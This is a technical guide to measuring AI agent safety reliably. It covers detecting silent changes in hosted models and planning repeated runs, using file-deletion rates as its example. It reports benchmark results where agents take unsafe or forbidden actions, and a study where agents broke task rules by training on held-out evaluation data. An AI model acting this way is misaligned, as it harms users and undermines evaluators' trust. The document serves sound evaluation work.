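A server fingerprint is a code that the provider returns with each response. OpenAI's definition of its `system_fingerprint` field, quoted in the thread *Seed param and reproducible output do not work* on its forum, says that the field represents the backend configuration and helps users notice changes that might affect repeatability. Users in another thread, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, object that the codes are of little use for tracking updates. A new code is a reason to check the model's behaviour, but an unchanged code is only weak evidence that the system is the same, because the definition doesn't say which parts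 of the system the code covers.

### When another model takes over

Safety filters can change which model is acting partway through a run. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a successful response whose `stop_reason` is "refusal". If the evaluation software has turned on fallbacks, another Claude model answers instead, and the `model` field of the response names it.

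Refusals and fallbacks can both distort a deletion rate. In Inspect, a refused run normally goes on to scoring. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that it typically scores zero, like a real failure at the task, so a count of deletions would record it as safe. If a fallback model answers, the run mixes the decisions of two models. Inspect records every fallback, and its `fail_on_refusal` setting turns a refusal into a visible error.

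According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the filters check everything the model reads, including files and web results, so text that evaluators plant in a scenario can trigger a fallback. Anthropic is also working on using "account trust signals", so two teams could get different decisions on identical requests sent from different accounts.

Repeated runs may not be independent either. After a fallback, Anthropic stores a record of which model served the conversation for about an hour, identified by a hash of the conversation's opening text. Later requests with the same opening can go straight to the fallback model. If this also applies to a fresh run of the same scenario, one fallback could redirect several repeats. Evaluators should therefore save the `model` field for every request, not just the name of the model they requested.

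### Three server bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, three separate bugs degraded Claude's answers at the same time. The dates below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and InfoQ (2025).

- On August 5, a routing error began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version with a context of one million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a change in load balancing sent more traffic the wrong way, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
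- On August 25, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to corrupt the generation of tokens, which put odd characters or broken code into some answers. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, disturbed the step that finds the likeliest next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

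Anthropic deployed the first fixes on September 2–4 and finished on September 18. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company's evaluations had missed the bugs and that it admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Claude runs on three kinds of chips, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause.

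A fault like this can easily go unnoticed in an average score. Suppose the deletion scenarios needed only one request each, and misrouting doubled the deletion rate from 4% to 8%. With 16% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would rise to 4.64%, or about one extra deletion per 156 runs. With 0.8% misrouted, it would rise to 4.03%.

Agents make many requests per run, so the bug could affect a larger share of agent runs than of single requests. If a router chose a server independently for each of 20 requests, 97% of runs would contain at least one misrouted request at the peak, and 15% at the earlier rate. If it kept each run on one server, the shares would be 16% and 0.8%. The evaluator of a hosted model usually doesn't know which kind of routing applies.

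### Three product changes in 2026

The next spring, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product. The changes also affected Anthropic's software kit for building agents and Cowork, but not the API.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence at medium effort. Users noticed the difference, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

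The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it faster to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity. It was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It released the fix on April 10.

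On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed that this line had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had removed the line by April 20.

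A team that tested Opus 4.6 through Claude Code in February and again in early April would have compared two different agents, even though the API still served the same model. Anthropic measured coding quality, not safety, so nobody knows whether the deletion rate changed. It plausibly could have, because an agent that works out on turn 3 that certain files are backups, then loses that reasoning by turn 12, has less reason to keep them.

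Evaluators who test through the API control the effort setting, the history and the system prompt. However, if people will use the agent through a product, an API test misses faults like these. Evaluators who test through the product should record its version, prevent automatic updates during the test, set the effort explicitly and use full model names. Even then, they would probably have missed the reasoning bug, because few evaluations leave a session idle for an hour. If real users take long breaks, some test scenarios should include them.

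### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Small changes to a model show up in these numbers long before they show up in the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a simple test for such changes.

1. Send the single letter "x" ten times, each time asking for one token of output and the log-probabilities.
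2. Average the values for each token.
3. Do the same later, and compute the average difference S between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. If two tokens have earlier averages of −0.50 and −1.20 and later averages of −0.62 and −1.10, S is (0.12 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.11.

4. Mix all 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compute S again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an S as large as the real one, conclude that something has changed.

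The random splits account for the ordinary variation that batching causes, because it appears in both groups. The test caught changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on one example. Across 290 altered versions of five small models, it separated altered from original models with a score of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test that asked 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

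Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the suspected changes has been confirmed. Of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and two others didn't answer.

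The main limit is access to log-probabilities. Only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) returned them. GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer them, and Anthropic's API didn't when *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed providers. Evaluators therefore can't use the most sensitive method on some of the agents they most want to test.

### Tests that need only text

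A method called B3IT achieves similar sensitivity using only the output text. It looks for "border inputs", very short prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely to come next, so that repeated requests at temperature 0 give different answers. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model stops giving one of the answers. Chauvin and Lalanne's team found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial that began before this search, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, sending each of five prompts three times, and found eight lasting changes, including the switch at Together AI. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

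With only three requests, two equally likely tokens produce three identical answers 25% of the time (2 × 1/8), which can be mistaken for a broken tie. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over the prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. B3IT also works best at temperature 0, which recent Claude and GPT models no longer accept.

For those models, evaluators can ask questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "pick a number", and compare how often each answer appears. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built such a test for relays, which resell access to other companies' models. They asked five questions 1,000 times each through a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API, and then 50 times each through the endpoint under test.

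A chi-squared test compares the counts for each question. Suppose the trusted copy answered "7" 700 times out of 1,000 and the relay did so 25 times out of 50. If both had the same preferences, a gap this large would occur about 3 times in 1,000. The method then combines the five results so that one strong difference can count even if the other questions show none. If the other four questions here were exactly uninformative, the combined probability would be about 1.4%, below the usual 5% limit.

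Miao and colleagues tried the test on all 240 pairings of 16 current models, including close relatives such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For the four models they examined in detail, it was correct in more than 99.5% of audits. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The test could also report a change when the model was the same but its settings had changed. This is a nuisance when checking a provider's honesty but useful for safety evaluation, since a changed setting can affect the agent too.

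The same test works without a relay. An evaluator without an independent copy of a closed model can use the provider's answers from before the evaluation as the reference.

### Can text reveal a cheaper number format?

The audits disagree about whether a provider's changes to a model can be detected. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of whole answers did little better for smaller models. Greedy decoding didn't help, because none of 100 answers from commercial services exactly matched those from the same model on a local machine.

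By contrast, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, detected a switch to 8-bit weights at the next hourly check. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests per check, turns the answers into vectors and measures the distance between two sets of answers. It accumulates evidence over time with e-values, statistics that remain valid when someone tests repeatedly and stops at the first alarm. It also detected changes of model, version and serving software immediately, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that 4-bit weights are detectable with some prompts and models but not with others.

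The results are compatible if detection depends mainly on the choice of prompts. Long answers to ordinary questions contain much variation unrelated to the number format, while hundreds of short answers to the same few prompts can show a small shift in preferences. Still, Leshin and colleagues report only one example of an 8-bit switch, so the absence of an alert does not prove that precision is unchanged.

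Providers of the same open-weight model differ greatly in stability. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored the Kimi K2 model at several companies. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, but no check of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, did. A month later, after an alarm at another provider, Parasail, the company confirmed that it had changed hardware suppliers after a machine failed. *Token Arena* (2026) scores how closely each host matches the developer's own API on 1,024 prompts. It calls a host faithful at 99.5 out of 100 or above and "quantized or modified" below 95. Evaluators who can choose a host can consult such comparisons first.

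Partial changes are harder to catch. If a share ε of requests goes to an altered model, and an altered model gives itself away in a share q of its answers, the number of requests needed to see at least one such answer with probability 1 − δ is

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Suppose an evaluator could detect a misrouted request from its answer half the time. For a 95% chance of detecting at least one, the evaluator would have needed about 38 requests when 16% were misrouted, and about 750 when 0.8% were. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore false alarms. In a control test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, up to 3% of answers from an unaltered model looked suspicious. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, only 0.4% of answers would be correctly flagged, too few to distinguish from false alarms at that rate.

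### Hardware attestation

The tests described so far infer what a server runs from its answers. Hardware attestation provides direct evidence. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the provider's own staff can't alter unnoticed. The hardware produces a signed measurement of the software and weights it has loaded. A user compares this with a published hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.

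Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 3% and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%.

Attestation would let two teams determine whether they used the same weights, even for a closed model, by comparing hashes without seeing the weights. It would not make the server's arithmetic repeatable. It also covers only the components that the provider includes in the measurement, so a safety filter on a separate machine could change undetected if it is left out. The provider has to offer attestation, and users must trust the chip's manufacturer.

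| Method | What the evaluator needs | Small changes it has caught | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities from the API | One step of fine-tuning | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| B3IT | Temperature at or near 0 | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably | About $0.52 a year for hourly checks of cheap endpoints |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 8-bit weights; a small temperature change after 18 checks | 800 short requests per check |
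| Choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | Text and a stored reference | A closely related model | $0.003–0.048 per audit |
| Hardware attestation | The provider's cooperation | Should show any change in the measured files | 3–15% lower throughput |

### Running a canary set

A canary set is a small, fixed set of prompts that evaluators send repeatedly to detect changes in the served model. For an agent on a closed API, the five choice questions are a good core. The team can add a dozen histories from real trajectories, cut off just before a risky tool call, to test the behaviour the team cares about. If the agent reads screenshots, some canaries need to include images, or a fault like the one in GPT-6 Sol will go unnoticed.

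The prompts should stay private during the test. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a provider can pass any test that uses public prompts by recognising them and sending only those to the genuine model. Most providers don't intend to do this, but keeping the prompts private takes no extra effort.

1. Before the evaluation, collect the reference answers on several days and at different hours, so that they include the normal effects of server load. Use the same account, region, service tier and product version as the evaluation.
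2. During the evaluation, repeat a shorter version every day, mixed in with the ordinary requests. Repeat it once more after the last run.
3. If the evaluation compares two agents, interleave them. Run both on the same scenario within the same hour, in random order, before moving to the next scenario.
4. Spread the repeats of each scenario over several days.
5. Read the provider's changelog and status page at the end, and save copies.

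Interleaving the agents' runs protects the comparison even if the canaries miss a change. Suppose one agent runs on days 1–3 and the other on days 4–6, and an update after day 3 raises both agents' deletion rates from 4% to 7%. The second agent looks worse although the two are equally risky. If the team instead interleaves their runs evenly across all six days, both average 5.5%. That figure describes neither version of the service, so the team should also check the daily rates. Interleaving can't cancel a change that affects only one agent, such as the routing error that affected only Sonnet 4, but that agent's daily rate will change while the other's stays level.

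Spreading the runs over time slightly raises the chance that a change occurs during the evaluation. The 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, or a 1.6% chance in any given week. The eight changes detected with B3IT imply a weekly chance of about 4.5%. But spreading the runs keeps the team from basing its whole result on a single afternoon when conditions may have been unusual.

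### Deciding what voids the results

Suppose the team compares the canary answers with the reference six times in a week and treats any result below p = 0.05 as an alarm. If the model doesn't change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Among 1,000 such evaluations, about 16 would contain a real change at the lower of the two rates above, and about 260 of the others would have a false alarm. Even if the canaries caught every real change, 94% of the evaluations with an alarm would have had no real change.

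With little extra effort, the team can use a stricter rule that requires p below 0.01, then pause the evaluation and repeat the canaries a few hours later with the same threshold. If the two results are independent, the probability of a false alarm is 0.0001 per check and 0.06% over six checks, or fewer than one evaluation in 1,000. In practice, both tests use the same reference, so an unrepresentative reference could cause a false alarm in both, which is another reason to collect it over several days. The stricter threshold will miss some small changes, but the team can recover part of that sensitivity by sending more canary requests. In Miao and colleagues' tests, 250 requests cost less than five cents.

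Before it sees any deletion counts, the team should write down how it will respond to an alarm. Otherwise it may be tempted to void only the results it dislikes.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| One alarm that the repeat doesn't confirm | Keep all runs and report the alarm |
| A confirmed alarm | Void the runs since the last quiet check, for both agents if they were interleaved; report the periods before and after separately, or start again |
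| The provider announces a relevant change, but the canaries are quiet | Treat it as a confirmed alarm from the announced date |
| A response names a fallback model | Keep the run if users have the same fallback, and report these runs separately |

A confirmed alarm means that the answers to the canaries changed, but the deletion rate may not have. The team can investigate by rerunning a sample of the earlier scenarios, but it usually can't return to the old version of the service.

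Before publishing, the team should store the canary prompts, reference answers and dates with the trajectories, and give them to any second team in confidence. The second team can send the same prompts before it starts. If the answers differ from the reference answers, it may be testing a different system, even if the model's name is the same.

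## Choosing how many runs to make

Even if the provider changes nothing, an agent that deletes files in 8 scenarios today may delete them in 6 or 11 tomorrow. The first deletion team ran each scenario once, so it can't tell how much its 4% result would change on a second run. Repeating the scenarios would show this, but each repeat needs a fresh sandbox and another long trajectory, and the same money could pay for new scenarios.

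### How much a whole benchmark varies

The largest measurement of this variation comes from coding agents. Bjarnason and colleagues used the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests score each repair. They combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (0 and the value each model's developers suggest). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories.

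The gap between the lowest and highest of a combination's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. At temperature 0 it was between 1.0 and 1.8, and it was no lower than at the suggested temperature for any pairing of model and scaffold. This shows that greedy decoding doesn't make scores stable, but not that it makes them noisier, because a standard deviation calculated from ten passes is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

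Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the point where two trajectories diverged. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, the median pair of runs in the simpler scaffold first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Both points are very early in a trajectory of thousands of tokens. Across the study, runs often diverged within the first few percent of the trajectory.

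An average can also stay steady while results for individual scenarios change. In the five repeats of *AgentLens*, for example, half the test points passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others. *WatchPoint* (2026) found that a smaller share, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), switched between pass and fail across runs of a web development test at temperature 0.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in much greater depth. An agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and they scored the result on a hidden set of a million flights. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairing averages (0.0095). When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker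 one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

Their data also include rule-breaking, which is closer to what a safety evaluation counts. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation. If every pairing broke the rules at that rate, 91% of three-run tests would contain no violation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so a team that kept the best-scoring result without checking it would have tended to pick a run that broke the rules.

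### At least once, or every time

Two measures describe what repeated runs add to the average. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an evaluator has m runs of each of N tasks, and task i succeeded in cᵢ of them, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

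where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take a task that succeeded in 4 of 5 runs. Of the 10 possible pairs of runs, 6 contain two successes, so the task adds 0.6 to the sum for pass^2. Every pair contains at least one success, so it adds 1 to the sum for pass@2.

DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run with the second scaffold, R2E-Gym. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

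In a safety test, a run succeeds if it contains no unsafe action. Pass^k is then the share of scenarios in which all k runs are safe, and pass@k is the share in which at least one is. Pass@k makes sense for code, where a user can discard four failed repairs and keep the fifth, but it is of little use for deletions, because one safe run doesn't restore the files lost in the other four. The complement of pass^k is more useful: the share of scenarios with at least one unsafe run out of k.

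The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 110 ordinary office requests that leave room for a harmful mistake, such as announcing someone's resignation in a shared calendar entry. Each agent attempted each task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five runs on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. But DeepSeek ranked above Gemini on the share of tasks with at least one safe run, 51.8% to 46.4%.

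Neither measure gives the unsafe-action rate. DeepSeek acted unsafely in every run on 48.2% of the tasks and had mixed results on 42.7%. Its rate per run could be from 57% to 82%, depending on how many runs of the mixed tasks were unsafe. Li and colleagues also built their first tasks by looking for requests that made another model act unsafely in two out of three runs, so none of these figures estimates how often the agents act unsafely in ordinary use.

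### Repeated runs in agent safety tests

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed repeated-run data on agent safety. It tests coding agents on 212 risky tasks and uses programs to check whether harm occurred, for instance whether a planted password reached an outside server. Each task has a harmless twin, and a task counts toward an agent's safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts. Feng and colleagues tested 11 models in up to five scaffolds, running every risky task four times. The table gives results for four of the models, as percentages of the combinations of task and scaffold that counted.

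| Model | Unsafe in an average run | Unsafe at least once in four | Never unsafe | Mixed | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.6 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1 | 25.4 | 74.6 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.0 | 59.6 | 40.4 | 16.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59.0 | 73.8 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 44.1 |

Most combinations got the same label in all four runs, but the overall unsafe rate still depends heavily on how evaluators count unsafe runs. Qwen3.8-Max's average unsafe rate per run is 2.5 points lower than Opus 4.8's, but the two are almost level when one unsafe run in four is enough to count a combination as unsafe. The benchmark's headline scores use this second rule, so they aren't comparable with single-run rates from other tests. Feng and colleagues also reran attempts that hit the time limit, which could shift the rates if slow runs were more or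 less dangerous than others.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested agents against a simulated user who keeps changing tactics to get them to take a forbidden action. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of configurations in one run and in 8% at least once in five runs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 42%. If every configuration had carried the same risk and the runs were independent, the five-run figures would have been 14% and 73%. Failures therefore cluster in certain configurations here too, but a single run still misses many of those where an agent can fail.

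Other safety tests have repeated only a part of their work, or measured something other than an agent's actions.

- *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 of its 155 cases three times with one agent. The overall rate of successful attacks was fairly stable, and in 27 of 30 categories the count varied by at most one. With about two cases per category, it could hardly have varied by much more.
- *RT-Safe* (2026) sent four models along eight routes in a simulated traffic environment under three random seeds. Collision counts varied little for two of the models and more for the other two.
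- *PASTABench* (2026) reran seven open-weight models eight times on 1,139 recorded trajectories. Most standard deviations were below one point and the largest was 1.22. These models were judging other agents' trajectories, though, so the small spread says little about how much an agent's own behaviour varies.

### Two sources of variance, two questions

Miller's division of variance shows what a repeat buys. If scenario i has a true unsafe rate of pᵢ, the between-scenario variance σ_b² is the variance of these rates, and the within-scenario variance σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Making K independent runs of each scenario divides only σ_w² by K, while using n independent scenarios divides both by n. The variance of the measured rate is therefore

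Var = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nK)

For safe-or-unsafe labels, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. At a rate of 4%, the sum is 0.0384. Suppose that for the deletion scenarios, 0.020 of this is variance between scenarios and 0.0184 is variance within them, as would happen if the agent deleted files in 54% of runs in about 15 scenarios and never in the other 185. The table gives the standard error of the rate, which is the square root of its variance, in percentage points.

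| Runs per scenario | For new scenarios of the same kind | For the same 200 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 0.21 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0 |

The right-hand column applies if a second team reruns the same 200 scenarios. Both teams then face the same 15 risky ones, so the spread between scenarios can't make their results differ, and only σ_w² / (nK) remains. With enough repeats, the teams should agree almost exactly.

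The middle column applies to a claim about the agent in general, such as "it deletes files in 4% of situations like these". For such a claim, the 200 scenarios are a sample, and another 200 written in the same way might include 10 risky ones or 20. Rerunning the same scenarios doesn't reduce this variation, so the standard error can't fall below √(0.020/200), or 1.00 point.

Published error bars often address only one of the two questions. *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of workspace agents, calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks, and states that they don't reflect variation across repeated executions. A common mistake is to pool all the runs and treat them as independent, which answers neither question. If the team does this with its 1,000 runs, it gets a standard error of 0.62, as with cached repeats. That is too small for new scenarios (1.09) and too large for the same ones (0.43).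 *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives this pooled formula for confidence intervals, although it uses the correct one later.

The formula also assumes that the n scenarios are independent. *AgentS4D* resamples tasks rather than cases because its 328 cases come from 76 source tasks. If the deletion team had made its 200 scenarios by varying 40 templates, and only the template affected the deletion rate, the floor would be √(0.020/40), or 2.24 percentage points instead of 1.00.

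### What the intraclass correlation measures

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses the same division as a single number:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

An ICC of 1 means each scenario gives the same label on every run. An ICC of 0 means all scenarios have the same rate and the labels differ only by chance. In the deletion example, the ICC is 0.52.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. GPT-4o with web search had the lowest ICC, on GAIA's hardest level. It answered 6.6% of those questions correctly, and about 70% of the variance was between repeated runs. GPT-5 with search scored 44.2% on the same questions,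 with an ICC of 0.63.

The safety results of Feng and colleagues imply ICCs between 0.55 and 0.87 for their 11 models. Those figures treat each task in each scaffold as a separate scenario, so they include differences between scaffolds. The formal checks in *AgentLens* imply an ICC of only about 0.36. A safety team therefore has to measure its own ICC instead of using one from another benchmark.

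Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. This advice can fail badly for safety rates. Suppose an update halves the agent's chance of deleting files in each of the 15 risky scenarios, from 54% to 27%. The overall rate falls from 4% to 2%, but the ICC also falls, from 0.52 to about 0.26, because the scenarios have become more alike. A team following the advice would therefore distrust an update that made the agent safer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a related point about judges, whose reliability statistics depend partly on which samples they scored. A team should report both variances because they are more informative than their ratio.

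### Days and judges that every run shares

The formula assumes that nothing shifts all the runs at once. If the team makes every run on one afternoon while the provider's servers are misbehaving, all 200 scenarios suffer together, and another 2,000 on the same afternoon would too. A judge that treats moving a file to the trash as a deletion has the same kind of effect. With D days or server sessions and J judges, the variance becomes

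Var = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nK) + σ_d² / D + σ_j² / J

Here σ_d² is the variance of the overall rate across sessions, and σ_j² is its variance across judges. This assumes that each session contains a similar mix of scenarios and that each judge labels every run. Neither n nor K appears in the last two terms. As an invented example, suppose the rate's standard deviation is 0.5 points across sessions and 1.5 points across judges.

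| Design, with five runs per scenario | Standard error for new scenarios |
|---|---|
| 200 scenarios, one session, one judge | 1.92 |
| 2,000 scenarios, one session, one judge | 1.62 |
| 200 scenarios, five sessions, three judges | 1.41 |

Ten times as many scenarios help less here than two extra judges and four extra days, which need no additional agent runs at all.

Feng and colleagues finished the first run of everything before they started the second, so their data allow a rough check for session effects. With no session effect, the within-scenario variance for Opus 4.8 (0.033, over 769 combinations) would give the overall rate a standard deviation of 0.65 points across the four passes. The observed standard deviation was 0.64 points. Over all 11 models, the observed variance averaged about 1.15 times the prediction, a difference that chance could easily produce. So there is no sign of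 a large session effect, but four passes can't exclude a small one, and a different provider in a different month might be less steady. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that the spread they measured includes any changes in the hosted models over the days of their experiment, which they could not separate out.

A judge can add two kinds of error. It may label the same trajectory differently when asked twice, but this noise averages out over many runs and is already included in σ_w². It may also consistently favor one label, and detecting that bias requires comparing its labels with those of another judge or a human.

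The noise from a single judge can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same chatbot answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' own inconsistency. But in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between different judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of one judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) scored five models on two tests, and on one, MindEval, the variance between judges was far larger than the variance between scenarios (0.52 against 0.03 for a Qwen model). None of these studies judged unsafe actions by agents, but they suggest that a second label should come from a different judge rather than the same one again.

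*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls adding more test items, the usual response to noise, "futile" when a judge favours one of the systems being compared, because the same preference affects every new item. The paper uses three runs per item because one run per item isn't enough to compute the design's noise floor.

Different judges can make the same mistake, and averaging their verdicts then makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. Li and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with three people on 300 trajectories, and it agreed with the majority 90% of the time. That much disagreement would be serious for a rare event. If a judge wrongly flagged even 1% of safe runs and caught every real deletion, a true rate of 4% would be measured as almost 5%. For deletions, the team can largely avoid the problem by using a program to check the disk.

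### A pilot, then an allocation

Before deciding how many runs to make, the team needs rough values for the two variances, which it can get by running every scenario twice. For a scenario with true rate p, the chance that two runs get different labels is 2p(1 − p), so the within-scenario variance σ_w² is half the share of scenarios whose label flips. In *WatchPoint*, 11.5% of tasks flipped, which gives a σ_w² of about 0.058.

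1. Decide whether the rate is meant to describe these scenarios or situations like them. If a second team will repeat the test exactly, the first is enough. A release decision usually needs the second.
2. Run the full set twice, on different days. With the variances in the example, about 7 of the 200 scenarios should flip. A pilot with 50 scenarios would produce about two flips, too few to estimate anything.
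3. Halve the share of flips to get σ_w². Subtract it from p(1 − p), where p is the rate over both passes, to get σ_b². Both values will be rough. Mustahsan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 runs per question before the ICC settled on structured tasks, and at least 32 on complex ones.
4. Choose n and K, using the costs discussed below, and write them down before looking at whether the rate is above or below the release threshold.
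5. Make the remaining runs in complete passes, each on a different day if possible, and keep the pilot runs as part of the result.
6. Have a second judge of a different kind label a random sample of the trajectories, including many that the first judge called safe.

If the number of runs is fixed and new scenarios are free, the team should always prefer new scenarios to more runs of existing ones. Mustahsan and colleagues show this with an example of 400 runs, where the variance between questions is five times the variance within a question. Running 100 questions 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each. The table shows the same effect for 1,000 runs of the deletion test.

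| Scenarios × runs | For new scenarios | For the same scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 200 × 5 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| 50 × 20 | 2.05 | 0.43 |

The right-hand column doesn't change, because only the total number of runs affects how well a test repeats on its own scenarios.

New scenarios are not free, however. Somebody has to write each one, build its sandbox and check its scoring rule. If a scenario costs c_s to create and each run costs c_r, the best number of runs per scenario is

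K = √( (c_s / c_r) × (σ_w² / σ_b²) )

With the variances in the example, and a scenario that costs 25 times as much as a run, K is 4.8, so about five runs per scenario is right. If a scenario costs the same as a run, K is just under 1. A team that uses somebody else's fixed benchmark can't add scenarios, so it can only add runs.

The team should give every scenario the same number of runs, or choose which ones get extra runs without looking at their labels. Repeating only the scenarios that showed a deletion in the first pass would bias the overall rate downward. In the example, about 8 of the 15 risky scenarios would do so. If the team ran each of those 8 four more times, about 54% of the new runs would show deletions, lowering their average deletion rate from 100% to 63%. The other 7 would stay at zero, so the overall rate would come out at 2.5% instead of 4%.

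Finding out whether a rare failure exists takes many more repeats of the same scenario than estimating an average rate. If an agent deletes files in one of every 50 runs on average, a team needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that agent security tests should report worst-case results and the frequency of critical failures alongside the mean. Teams may want to run the extra repeats for a few scenarios with very severe consequences and keep them out of the overall average.

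### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two agents, or two versions of one, the team has to decide which difference it wants to be able to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of complete passes per agent as

passes ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

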